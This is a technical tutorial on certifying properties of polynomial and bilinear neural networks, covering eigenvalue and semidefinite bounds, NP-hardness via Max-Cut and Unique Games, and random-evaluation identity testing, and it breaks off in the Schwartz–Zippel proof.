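# Certifying Properties of Polynomial Neural Networks: What Is NP-Hard and What Can Be Proved

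## Writing a network as a polynomial and stating what is to be proved

A neural network is a function whose formula contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned from examples during training. Developers usually check a trained network by running it on test inputs, but this doesn't guarantee how it will behave on other inputs. Formal verification tries to prove that a statement about the output holds for every input in a stated set, for instance that no small change to a given photograph alters the predicted class.

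Much of the difficulty in certifying a neural network comes from the nonlinear functions between its layers. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU network is made of linear pieces whose number can grow exponentially with depth. The layers of a polynomial network only add and multiply, so a single polynomial gives its output for every input, and proofs about the network can use the many known results on when a polynomial stays above zero. How much can be proved this way depends on the number of inputs, the degree of the polynomial and the exact statement to be proved.

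### One bilinear layer is a set of quadratic forms

The standard building block is the bilinear layer,

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where x is a vector of n inputs, W and V are weight matrices with n columns, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. It simplifies the gated linear unit of current language models, which computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) for some nonlinear function σ. Leave out σ and only products remain.

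Write w_a and v_a for the a-th rows of W and V. The a-th output is then (w_aᵀx)(v_aᵀx), a product of two linear functions. Usually the quantity of interest is a weighted combination of these outputs, such as the score of one class. Collect the weights of that combination in a vector u, the output direction. Then

uᵀg(x) = Σ_a u_a (w_aᵀx)(v_aᵀx) = xᵀ(Wᵀ diag(u) V)x,

where diag(u) is the diagonal matrix with u on its diagonal. The matrix in the middle need not be symmetric. But for any matrix M the numbers xᵀMx and xᵀMᵀx are equal, so averaging M with its transpose changes nothing, and the output becomes

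uᵀg(x) = xᵀQx, with Q = ½(Wᵀ diag(u) V + Vᵀ diag(u) W).

This is a quadratic form, a polynomial whose terms all have degree 2, and Q determines it completely. Because Q is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues and orthogonal eigenvectors. In practice, another matrix P follows the layer, and Pᵀu then replaces u. Biases can be included by appending a constant 1 to the input, which adds linear and constant terms to the quadratic ones.

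Stacking the symmetric matrices of all the outputs gives a three-way array, the interaction tensor, with entries b_aij = ½(w_ai v_aj + w_aj v_ai). Each entry b_aij measures how strongly inputs i and j jointly affect output a. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed such layers as a way to understand networks from their weights. A bilinear layer is a fixed sum of pairwise interactions, whereas the set of active units in a ReLU layer depends on the input, and finding it means running the layer.

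In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) computed Q for each class of small trained image classifiers and examined its eigenvectors. The leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes or whole digits for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and resembled edge detectors for clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). Only a few eigenvalues were large, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. They also used the weights alone to build image overlays that made the classifier misread digits. In a six-layer language model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that flips the sentiment of the next word after "not", an example they describe as cherry-picked.

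None of this is a proof about all inputs, although Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could bound a layer's output by measuring the weights an explanation leaves out. Their method also needs meaningful output directions. In deeper models they got these from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks fitted to a dataset, so the analysis there did not rest on weights alone.

### Stacking layers doubles the degree

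When the outputs of one bilinear layer feed into another, each new output is a product of two quadratics, which has degree 4. A third layer gives degree 8, and L layers give degree 2^L. Every term has exactly that degree unless the network has a constant input. A constant input lets the network also express all the lower degrees, which real tasks often need, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. The network is still a polynomial if it has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

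A small case shows the mechanics. Take two inputs and a first layer with

h₁ = x₁ · x₂ and h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂².

The second layer squares each of these (it has W = V = the identity matrix), and the output direction is u = (2, 1). The network computes

p(x) = 2h₁² + h₂² = 2x₁²x₂² + x₁⁴ − 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴.

The mixed terms cancel, which is not visible from either layer alone. The closed form, the polynomial written out as coefficients, makes such facts easy to see.

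For larger networks, the closed form has too many coefficients to write out. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to C(n+d, d) coefficients, where C(n+d, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from n+d. With ten inputs, this maximum is 66 for one layer, 1,001 for two, 43,758 for three and about 5.3 million for four. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is 308,505 for one layer, over 15 billion for two and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for three. By comparison, a three-layer bilinear network of width 256 on the same pixels has fewer than 700,000 weights.

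A network with so few weights cannot produce every polynomial of that degree. For one variable, *Deep Univariate Polynomial and Conformal Approximation* (2025) gives d₁ + … + d_L − L + 2 free parameters for a composition of polynomials with degrees d₁ to d_L. A composition of ten quadratics therefore has 12 free parameters, while a general polynomial of the same degree, 1,024, has 1,025 coefficients. Networks represent only a small subset of the polynomials of a given degree, so they might be easier to reason about than arbitrary ones.

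It is therefore useful to distinguish two descriptions of the same function. The closed form suits algebraic tests, but its size grows very quickly with depth. The layered computation stays small. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that its storage grows linearly with the number of layers, and they compare whole networks layer by layer without writing out the full tensor. An intermediate option is to treat every hidden unit as an extra variable and write each layer as a list of quadratic equations, here h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂². This keeps the degree at 2 or below but adds variables and some constraints.

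Results for one kind of polynomial network often carry over to another. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks that raise each unit to a fixed power. When the power is 2, each layer is a bilinear layer with W = V. Conversely, the identity ab = ¼(a+b)² − ¼(a−b)² turns any bilinear layer into a layer of squares with twice as many units.

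### Which parts of a real network break the form

The ReLU, the σ in a gated unit, and the softmax in attention are not polynomials. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier words, and its softmax exponentiates each input and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Sharkey's analysis of a one-layer language model keeps the softmax weights as separate factors, so the expression is polynomial only when those weights are held fixed.

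The cleaner fix is to replace softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns, as bilinear attention does. The resulting layer has degree 5 in its input, according to Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found that the version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed roughly 4% more data to reach the same loss. After several caveats about speed and tuning, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. Riggs's models also normalise the attention queries and keys, so a small part of them is still not polynomial. Dooms and colleagues compared stacks of one to four bilinear layers with ReLU networks on photographs of house numbers. The bilinear stacks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate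 at every depth, reaching 86.5% against 88.0% with four layers.

The loss in performance looks modest at these sizes, but the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed language models still use gated units by default. It concludes that using a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. That conclusion may be too strong, since Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, report fine-tuning an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear variant. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) adds back an activation function designed to keep the readable weight structure while matching gated units. That function is a square whose sign depends on its input, which is not a polynomial, so the network loses the algebra that proofs need.

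Normalisation is the hardest obstacle to writing a network as a polynomial, because *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) reports that virtually all modern networks use it. The usual version in language models, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Because of the square root and the division, a network with RMSNorm between its layers is not a polynomial, even if the rest of it is. There are partial remedies. Dooms and colleagues divide by a single average during training and afterwards multiply that constant into a neighbouring weight matrix, which keeps the network polynomial. Normalising just before the final scores is also acceptable for some purposes. If one positive number divides all the scores, their ranking stays the same, so the class with the highest score can still be determined by comparing polynomials.

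Where normalisation remains, it limits which inputs the next layer can receive. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) describes RMSNorm as a projection onto a sphere, apart from a learned rescaling of each coordinate. In n dimensions the sphere has radius √n. LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the mean of the entries, which *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes as removing the component along the all-ones vector. Before rescaling, its outputs lie on a sphere of the same radius inside the set of vectors whose entries sum to zero. The learned rescaling is linear, so the W and V that follow can absorb it. Implementations usually add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which shortens the vectors slightly, so a careful proof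 covers the whole ball. Some recent designs go further, such as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), which keeps every hidden state of a language model on one sphere from layer to layer. A sphere is therefore the natural input set for proofs about the polynomial part of a network between two normalisations.

### Properties and domains

A statement to be proved consists of a property and a domain. Four properties cover most of what users ask for. In the table, p and q are network outputs and f_i is the score of class i.

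| Property | What must hold for every x in the domain | The same as nonnegativity |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | p(x) ≤ c | c − p(x) ≥ 0 |
| Positive classification margin | f_i(x) > f_j(x) for every other class j | f_i(x) − f_j(x) − ε ≥ 0 for some ε > 0 |
| Equality of two networks | p(x) = q(x) | p(x) − q(x) ≥ 0 and q(x) − p(x) ≥ 0 |
| Convexity | the matrix of second derivatives ∇²p(x) never curves downwards | yᵀ∇²p(x)y ≥ 0 for every vector y |

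The right-hand column shows why so much of the subject comes down to whether a given polynomial is ever negative. A bound p ≤ c holds exactly when c − p is nonnegative, and if p has degree 4, so does c − p. The margin row needs its ε because "greater than zero" is a stricter condition than "at least zero", but on a closed and bounded domain a continuous function that is always positive also stays above some positive constant. Testing an equality directly is much faster than testing it as a pair of inequalities. Checking convexity doubles the number of variables, because the condition must hold for every direction y, and convexity is defined only on a convex domain.

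Most work on robustness concerns the margin. Alexandr and colleagues define it for a ball of radius ε around a test input that the network assigns to class i. The margin is the smallest value of f_i − f_j over all points in the ball and all other classes j. If it is positive, no perturbation of length below ε changes the prediction.

The choice of domain matters as much as the property. Over all of space, a polynomial rarely has an upper bound. For example, doubling x multiplies a quadratic form by four, so a quadratic form that is positive anywhere has no upper bound. On a sphere or a ball, every polynomial has a maximum. The values of a form of degree d on the unit sphere determine its values everywhere else, since p(tx) = t^d p(x). A box, with each input between two limits, suits pixels and physical measurements, and discrete points suit binary features and words from a fixed vocabulary.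 Like the network, each of these domains can be described with polynomials: x₁² + … + x_n² = 1 for the unit sphere, 1 − x_i² ≥ 0 for each input in a box with limits −1 and 1, and x_i² = 1 for each input that is plus or minus one.

### Proofs, counterexamples and the cost of finding them

Return to p(x) = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ and suppose the claim is that p ≤ 1 on the unit circle. There x₁² + x₂² = 1, so

1 − p(x) = (x₁² + x₂²)² − x₁⁴ − x₂⁴ = 2x₁²x₂²,

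which is twice a square and cannot be negative. That line of algebra is a certificate: a finite object that proves the property for every input in the domain and that anyone can check by multiplying out. The stronger claim p ≤ 0.9 is false, and the point (1, 0), where p equals 1, is a counterexample. Checking a counterexample means running the network once. Finding either object can be far harder than checking it.

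A verifier is sound if whatever it certifies is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer. Random testing can find counterexamples but can never certify anything. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is a valid but possibly loose bound on the original, and return "unknown" when the bound is too loose. Alexandr and colleagues describe the trade-off between exact methods, which may take exponential time, and relaxations that scale but can fail on hard instances.

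In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A question is in NP if every yes-answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every no-answer does. If each input coordinate is plus or minus one, the question "Does some input give p(x) > c?" is in NP, because an input that exceeds the bound is the proof. "Is p(x) ≤ c for every input?" is in coNP, because the same input refutes it. Real-valued inputs need more care, as the worst point may have irrational coordinates or need very many digits. Verification questions therefore tend to be in coNP, where a false claim has a short refutation but a true one may have no short proof.

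A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so it can be solved in polynomial time only if P = NP. If finding a violation of a bound is NP-hard for some family of networks, and NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then no system of certificates has short proofs for all the true bounds in that family.

NP-hardness describes the worst case over a family of networks, so a particular trained network may still be easy to certify. The input length also depends on how the network is described. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of coefficients of the closed form can still take exponential time in the network's depth.

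The main tool for the tractable cases is the positive semidefinite matrix, a symmetric matrix M with xᵀMx ≥ 0 for every vector x. This condition is equivalent to M having no negative eigenvalues, and also to M = BᵀB for some matrix B. Such a B certifies that xᵀMx is never negative, because xᵀMx = ‖Bx‖², a sum of squares of linear functions. An output of one bilinear layer without biases is therefore never negative exactly when its matrix Q is positive semidefinite, which a computer can test in time roughly proportional to n³.

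A semidefinite program in standard form minimises a linear function of the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix X, subject to linear equations in those entries. To bound a quadratic form xᵀQx, we rewrite it as trace(QX) with X = xxᵀ, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. This makes the objective linear in X. Every matrix xxᵀ is positive semidefinite and has rank 1. Dropping the rank condition gives a relaxation, which is a semidefinite program over a larger set of matrices. The maximum of trace(QX) over that set is at least the true maximum of xᵀQx, so it is a sound upper bound.

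Interior-point algorithms solve these programs to any chosen precision in polynomial time under mild conditions, such as that some positive definite X satisfies the equations and that the solutions have a known size bound. The running time grows steeply with the size of the matrix. Because the algorithms use floating-point numbers, numerical error can leave the matrix with an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁹, which means it is not positive semidefinite. To get a proof, one rounds the solution to exact fractions, loosens the claimed bound slightly to absorb the error, and checks the result in exact arithmetic.

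## Bounding a quadratic output over a sphere or a box

A network with one bilinear layer and one output direction computes xᵀQx for a symmetric matrix Q. How hard this output is to bound depends mostly on the domain. The exact maximum over a sphere is an eigenvalue of Q, but computing the maximum over a box is NP-hard. The practical choice for a box is therefore a semidefinite relaxation, whose error has a known bound for several classes of matrix.

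### On a sphere, the exact bound is an eigenvalue

Let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_n be the eigenvalues of Q, with orthonormal eigenvectors e₁, …, e_n. A unit vector x has coordinates c_i = e_iᵀx in this basis, and their squares sum to 1. Therefore

xᵀQx = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_n c_n² ≤ λ₁(c₁² + … + c_n²) = λ₁,

with equality at x = e₁. The same argument shows that the minimum is λ_n.

On a sphere of radius r, both values are multiplied by r². Right after an RMSNorm without rescaling, where r = √n, the output is at most nλ₁. After a LayerNorm, it is at most n times the largest eigenvalue of Q restricted to vectors whose entries sum to zero. On a full ball, the maximum is r²λ₁ if λ₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, because the ball contains the origin.

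To certify a bound γ on the unit sphere, one shows that γI − Q is positive semidefinite. One sets γ slightly above the computed λ₁ and checks this condition in exact arithmetic. For an MNIST image, the eigenvalue computation takes on the order of 5 × 10⁸ operations, roughly a second on a laptop.

Pearce and colleagues plotted eigenvectors for each digit. Among all inputs of a given length, the top eigenvector gets the highest score for its digit. But it usually has negative entries, and pixels can't be negative, so the sphere bound may be far above the score of any real image.

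The same test applied to Q_i − Q_j compares classes i and j. Class i outscores class j at every nonzero input exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of this difference is positive. A useful classifier shouldn't have this property, since each class must score highest at some input. Most margin claims therefore concern the neighbourhood of one input.

### A ball around a test input adds linear terms

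Let a be the test input and write x = a + δ. Then

xᵀQx = δᵀQδ + 2(Qa)ᵀδ + aᵀQa,

so linear terms appear even in a network without biases. The general task is to maximise f(δ) = δᵀQδ + 2bᵀδ + c over ‖δ‖ ≤ r. This is the trust-region problem, named after optimisation methods that trust a quadratic model only within a certain radius. The function can have local maxima that are not global, but the problem still has a polynomial-time solution.

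Suppose that for some γ and some λ ≥ 0

γ − f(δ) = λ(r² − ‖δ‖²) + s(δ),

where s is a quadratic polynomial that is never negative. Inside the ball both terms on the right are nonnegative, so f ≤ γ there. The polynomial s is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix

[ λI − Q  −b ; −bᵀ  γ − c − λr² ]

is positive semidefinite. Finding the smallest γ is therefore a semidefinite program with two unknown numbers, λ and γ.

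The S-lemma, a theorem from control theory, guarantees that if r > 0 and f ≤ γ on the ball, then a suitable λ exists, so every true bound has a proof of this form. This holds because the pairs of values (xᵀAx, xᵀBx) of two quadratic forms always fill a convex set in the plane, so a straight line can separate the values that occur from those that would violate the bound. The slope of that line gives λ. With three or more forms, the set need not be convex, and the guarantee can fail.

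There is also a faster way to compute the answer. Put β_i = e_iᵀb. For each λ greater than both λ₁ and 0, the best bound is

γ(λ) = c + λr² + Σ_i β_i²/(λ − λ_i).

This function is convex in λ, so after one eigenvalue decomposition, a one-dimensional search finds the best λ. If b is orthogonal to the top eigenvectors, the best λ can lie at the end of the allowed range, and the terms with β_i = 0 then drop out of the sum.

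That happens in a small example. Let the margin between two classes be m(x) = x₁² − x₂², the second hidden unit of the earlier two-layer network, and let the test input be (2, 0), where m = 4. With x = (2 + δ₁, δ₂), multiplying out confirms that

m(x) = 2(δ₁ + 1)² + (r² − δ₁² − δ₂²) + (2 − r²).

In the ball of radius r, the first two terms are nonnegative, so the margin is at least 2 − r². The prediction therefore cannot change when r < √2. This radius is the best possible, since the point (1, 1) lies at distance √2 from the test input and has margin 0.

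### On a box, the same question contains Max-Cut

Bounding the same quadratic form over the box where each input lies between −1 and 1 involves n constraints, x_i² ≤ 1, so the S-lemma no longer applies.

Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible join one group to the other. To turn a graph into a bilinear layer, give the layer one input per vertex and one hidden unit per edge. The unit for the edge between i and j computes (x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j), and its output weight is ¼. The output is

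p(x) = ¼ Σ_edges (x_i − x_j)².

At a corner of the box, vertex i is in one of the two groups depending on whether x_i is 1 or −1. An edge contributes 1 if its ends lie in different groups and 0 otherwise, so p(x) is the number of edges in the cut. Because p is a sum of squares of linear functions, it is convex and therefore reaches its maximum over the box at a corner.

A verifier that could always decide whether p ≤ c on the box could also decide whether every cut has at most c edges. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) states that Max-Cut is NP-hard. The reduction needs only a simple bilinear layer with W = V, no biases, and every weight in W equal to 0, 1 or −1.

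For other matrices, the maximum over the box may lie inside it, as with −x₁². If the diagonal of Q is zero, p is linear in each input separately, so its maximum and minimum occur at corners. At the corners, the diagonal contributes only the constant Q₁₁ + … + Q_nn, since x_i² = 1.

### The semidefinite bound and its certificate

The simplest bound for a box uses the sphere through its corners. Every corner has length √n, so the output at every corner is at most nλ₁. This bound can be very loose. For example, the form x₁x₂ has maximum 1 on the box, but its λ₁ is ½, so with n inputs the bound is n/2.

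A better bound gives each input its own multiplier. Let D be a diagonal matrix for which D − Q is positive semidefinite. At every corner

xᵀQx ≤ xᵀDx = D₁₁x₁² + … + D_nn x_n² = D₁₁ + … + D_nn.

If the diagonal entries of D are nonnegative, the bound also holds throughout the box. The eigenvalue bound is the special case where these entries all equal λ₁. For x₁x₂, setting D₁₁ = D₂₂ = ½ and all other entries to zero gives the exact maximum, 1. Finding the D with the smallest sum of entries is a semidefinite program, and that D certifies the bound.

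The smallest sum of the D_ii equals the maximum of the earlier relaxation, which maximises trace(QX) over positive semidefinite matrices X, here with ones on the diagonal. The two are equal by strong duality, which holds because X = I is strictly feasible. Any such X has entries X_ij = v_iᵀv_j for some unit vectors v₁, …, v_n, so the relaxation replaces each sign x_i with a unit vector v_i in up to n dimensions.

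Linear terms need one more variable. On the corners, xᵀQx + 2bᵀx has the same maximum as xᵀQx + 2x₀bᵀx, where x₀ is an extra variable equal to 1 or −1, because flipping every sign turns a solution with x₀ = −1 into one with x₀ = 1. Linear terms arise, for example, when a pixel range such as [0, 1] is shifted and rescaled to [−1, 1]. The bound remains sound, but the larger matrix may belong to a different class from Q, with a weaker guarantee. For example, if Q is positive semidefinite and b is nonzero, the larger matrix is never positive semidefinite, because its diagonal entry for x₀ is zero.

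The smallest interesting example has three inputs:

S = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃.

At a corner, each xᵢ is ±1, so the identity (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + 2S gives S = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − 1.5. The sum of three odd numbers is odd, so its square is at least 1 and S ≥ −1. The point (1, 1, −1) attains this bound. Because S has no diagonal terms, it is linear in each variable, so −1 is also the minimum over the whole box.

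Both relaxations give −1.5. The matrix of S has ½ in every off-diagonal position and eigenvalues 1, −½ and −½, so the minimum on the sphere of radius √3 is 3 × (−½) = −1.5. The semidefinite relaxation attains −1.5 with three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another, since each pair has inner product −½. No smaller value is possible, because the three inner products always sum to ½‖v₁ + v₂ + v₃‖² − 1.5.

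The gap of 1/2 arises because the relaxation ignores the fact that an odd sum of integers can't be zero. Adding the linear inequality X₁₂ + X₂₃ + X₁₃ ≥ −1, which holds for every choice of signs, closes the gap. A proof with degree-4 polynomials also reaches −1. Including these inequalities for every triple of inputs, with all their sign variants, adds a number of constraints proportional to n³.

### How random rounding limits the error

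The relaxation gives a sound bound for any Q. To show that the bound is never too far from the true value, we convert the vectors v_i back into signs and compare the value those signs achieve with the bound. Michel Goemans and David Williamson introduced this argument for Max-Cut in the 1990s. They draw a random vector h with independent Gaussian entries and set x_i to the sign of hᵀv_i. This splits space with a random hyperplane through the origin and assigns each vertex to the side where its vector lies.

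Two vectors at angle θ land on different sides with probability θ/π. In the relaxation, the edge between them counts for (1 − cos θ)/2. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, write the guarantee as the smallest ratio of these two quantities over all angles. It is about 0.878, at an angle near 134°. The rounded cut therefore has, on average, at least 0.878 times the relaxation's value. No cut can be larger than the maximum, so

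maximum ≤ semidefinite bound ≤ maximum/0.878 ≈ 1.14 × maximum.

Minimizing S is equivalent to finding the maximum cut of a triangle graph, since the cut size is (3 − S)/2. The true maximum is 2 edges and the relaxation gives 2.25, so the ratio is 0.889, which is close to the worst case. The relaxation's three vectors are 120° apart, so rounding separates each pair with probability 2/3 and the expected cut is 2 edges, which is optimal.

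The same calculation covers interactions of either sign. Buhai and colleagues describe the guarantee for objectives that are sums of nonnegative multiples of 1 + x_ix_j and 1 − x_ix_j. At the corners of the box, a quadratic form equals such a sum plus a nonnegative constant whenever each diagonal entry of Q is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. For layers with such a Q, the certified bound exceeds the true maximum by at most 14%.

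Yurii Nesterov proved a factor of 2/π ≈ 0.637 for positive semidefinite matrices in general. A network's output has a positive semidefinite matrix Q if its hidden units are all squares and its output weights are nonnegative. Under the same rounding, the average of x_ix_j is (2/π) arcsin(X_ij). The power series of arcsin(X_ij) begins with X_ij and has only nonnegative coefficients. Entrywise powers of a positive semidefinite matrix are also positive semidefinite, so the matrix with entries arcsin(X_ij) − X_ij is too. Its trace product with Q is therefore nonnegative, so the rounded value is on average at least (2/π) trace(QX). The bound is thus at most π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the true maximum.

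A bipartite form xᵀAy multiplies inputs from one group by inputs from another, as when W acts on one part of the input and V on a different part. Its terms can have either sign, so small distortions from rounding can add up to a large error in the total. Changing the vectors before rounding fixes this. Let c = ln(1 + √2). If the original vectors for x_i and y_j have inner product t, one can construct new unit vectors with inner product sin(ct). Rounding these gives x_i y_j an average of exactly (2c/π)t, so every term, and therefore the total, shrinks by the same factor on average. The construction treats the two groups of vectors differently, so it needs a bipartite form.

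The resulting factor is π/(2c) ≈ 1.782. The best constant that works for all bipartite forms is Grothendieck's constant, K_G, which *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (Khot and Naor, 2011) places between 1.676 and 1.782. The paper also shows how to handle 0/1 inputs. If one row and one column are added to A so that all row and column sums are zero, the largest absolute value of xᵀAy over 0/1 inputs is a quarter of the maximum over ±1 inputs for the enlarged matrix. The same factor K_G therefore applies to binary features.

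For an arbitrary symmetric matrix with zero diagonal, the guarantee weakens to a factor proportional to log n. The zero diagonal makes the output average 0 over random signs, so the maximum is never negative and an approximation ratio makes sense. Here the rounding keeps the Gaussian numbers z_i = hᵀv_i, whose products z_i z_j average exactly X_ij. It divides each z_i by a threshold T, clips the result to [−1, 1], and independently picks x_i as 1 or −1 so that its average is the clipped number. Dividing by T shrinks the average output by a factor of T². With T of order √(log n), numbers beyond the threshold are so rare that clipping changes little, and the total loss is a factor of order log n.

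All these factors describe the worst matrix in a class. For a particular layer, the error is at most the gap between the semidefinite bound and the output at the best rounded corner. If the output at that corner violates the claimed bound, the corner is a counterexample. An approximation factor does not settle every margin question, because a margin is typically a constant minus a quadratic form, and the 1.14 factor guarantees a proof only if the constant exceeds 1.14 times the form's maximum.

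### Which of these factors are the best possible

For three of the four classes, no polynomial-time relaxation or other polynomial-time method can improve on the factor unless P = NP.

| Quadratic form on ±1 inputs | Semidefinite bound, as a multiple of the true maximum | Is it NP-hard to guarantee a smaller multiple? |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | at most about 1.14 | Yes, by the Unique Games theorem and by a direct proof |
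| Positive semidefinite | at most π/2 ≈ 1.57 | Yes, without the Unique Games theorem |
| Bipartite | at most K_G, which is below 1.783 | Yes, by the Unique Games theorem |
| General, zero diagonal | of order log n | The theorem does not settle the log n factor |

The Unique Games theorem concerns systems of equations that each fix the difference of two variables, such as x_i − x_j = c_ij modulo a prime. They are called "unique" because the value of one variable in an equation determines the other. If some assignment satisfies every equation, it is easy to find one by guessing the value of one variable and solving for the rest. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the task becomes hard once a small fraction of the equations may fail. Many results on the limits of semidefinite relaxations depended on this conjecture.

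OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes results that an internal model produced, including a proof that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. For every fixed ε and δ between 0 and ½, the theorem gives a polynomial-time translation of logical formulas (the NP-complete problem 3SAT) into Unique Games systems over a fixed set of values. If the formula has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations. If it has none, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ of them. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a formalisation of the full statement in 475 files of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

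For Max-Cut, Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed in 2007 that beating a ratio of 0.878 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds. Without the conjecture, the best earlier hardness result ruled out only ratios above 16/17 ≈ 0.941, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). The theorem closes that gap. The same release includes a second, direct proof, listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that beating 0.878 is NP-hard even on simple unweighted graphs. This proof relies on older hardness results instead of Unique Games.

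The formulas in Buhai and colleagues show that it is hard to distinguish graphs where some cut contains about 84.5% of the edges from graphs where every cut contains at most about 74.2%. If P ≠ NP, then among the bilinear layers built from such graphs with m edges, every sound polynomial-time verifier must fail to prove the bound 0.84m for some layer whose true maximum is below 0.75m, because otherwise it could distinguish the two kinds of graph. Adding the triangle inequalities that repaired S, or any other constraints that keep the running time polynomial, can't remove this limit.

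For sparse layers, in which each input interacts with at most d others, Buhai and colleagues obtain a slightly better ratio, 0.878 plus a gain of order 1/(d log d). Their method slightly shifts each rounding threshold according to the signs that neighbouring inputs favour. They prove that this gain is optimal up to logarithmic factors, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture and that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve all of NP. Only the second assumption is still needed. For a dense layer with hundreds of interactions per input, the gain is negligible.

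For positive semidefinite forms, NP-hardness was proved without the new theorem. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (2014) shows that it is NP-hard to approximate a problem with objective ‖Bx‖ better than a factor of √(2/π). When Q = BᵀB, ‖Bx‖ is the square root of xᵀQx, so squaring the factor gives Nesterov's 2/π for the form itself. *Approximation algorithms for noncommutative CSPs* (2023) also describes 2/π as sharp unless P = NP.

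The theorem makes the largest difference for bipartite forms. Khot and Naor report that earlier results assuming only P ≠ NP ruled out factors below 13/12 ≈ 1.08, far from K_G. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* lists Grothendieck's inequality among the optimal hardness results that rely on the conjecture. Now that the conjecture is proved, K_G is the exact threshold for polynomial-time algorithms, although its numerical value is not known precisely.

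For general forms with zero diagonal, Khot and O'Donnell (2009) constructed n-vertex graphs on which the semidefinite bound exceeds the true maximum by a factor of order log n, so a better analysis of this relaxation could improve its guarantee by at most a constant factor. This is weaker than NP-hardness, since another polynomial-time method might do better on the same graphs. Any such method must still lose at least a factor of K_G, because bipartite forms also have zero diagonal. The theorem does not directly raise this factor to log n, because it holds for fixed ε and δ, which would have to shrink as n grows. Xie describes the reduction's exponent and alphabet size as tower-like in the inverse of its error parameter, so shrinking the error this way would quickly make the reduction too large to run in polynomial time.

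## Checking whether two networks compute the same polynomial

Bounding even a single bilinear layer over a box is NP-hard. Testing whether two networks compute the same polynomial is far easier, and takes little compute even for networks with dozens of layers. Five bilinear layers on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image have degree 32, and a general polynomial of that degree has about 3 × 10⁵⁷ coefficients. The test avoids computing these coefficients by comparing the two networks' outputs at a few random inputs.

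Let p and q be the two networks' outputs, and let D = p − q. The networks compute the same polynomial exactly when all the coefficients of D are zero. Computer scientists call checking this polynomial identity testing. They usually state the problem for arithmetic circuits, which start from variables and constants and only add and multiply. Every polynomial network is an arithmetic circuit.

### A nonzero polynomial is rarely zero at a random point

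The test rests on the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let D be a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d in n variables, with coefficients in a field (a number system that allows division by anything except zero). Let S be a finite set of numbers from that field, and draw x₁, …, x_n independently and uniformly from S. Then

Pr[D(x) = 0] ≤ d/|S|.

The proof is by induction on n. With one variable, D has at most d roots, so a random draw hits one of them with probability at most d/|S|. With more variables, group the terms by powers of the last one:

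D = D_k x_n^k + … + D₁x_n + D₀.

Each D_i is a polynomial in the other n − 1 variables, and k is the highest power that occurs, so D_k is not the zero polynomial. Its degree is at most d − k. By the induction hypothesis, D_k is zero at the values drawn for x₁, …, x_{n−1} with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it is not zero, substituting these values leaves a polynomial of degree k in x_n alone, and the value drawn for x_n is one of its roots with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

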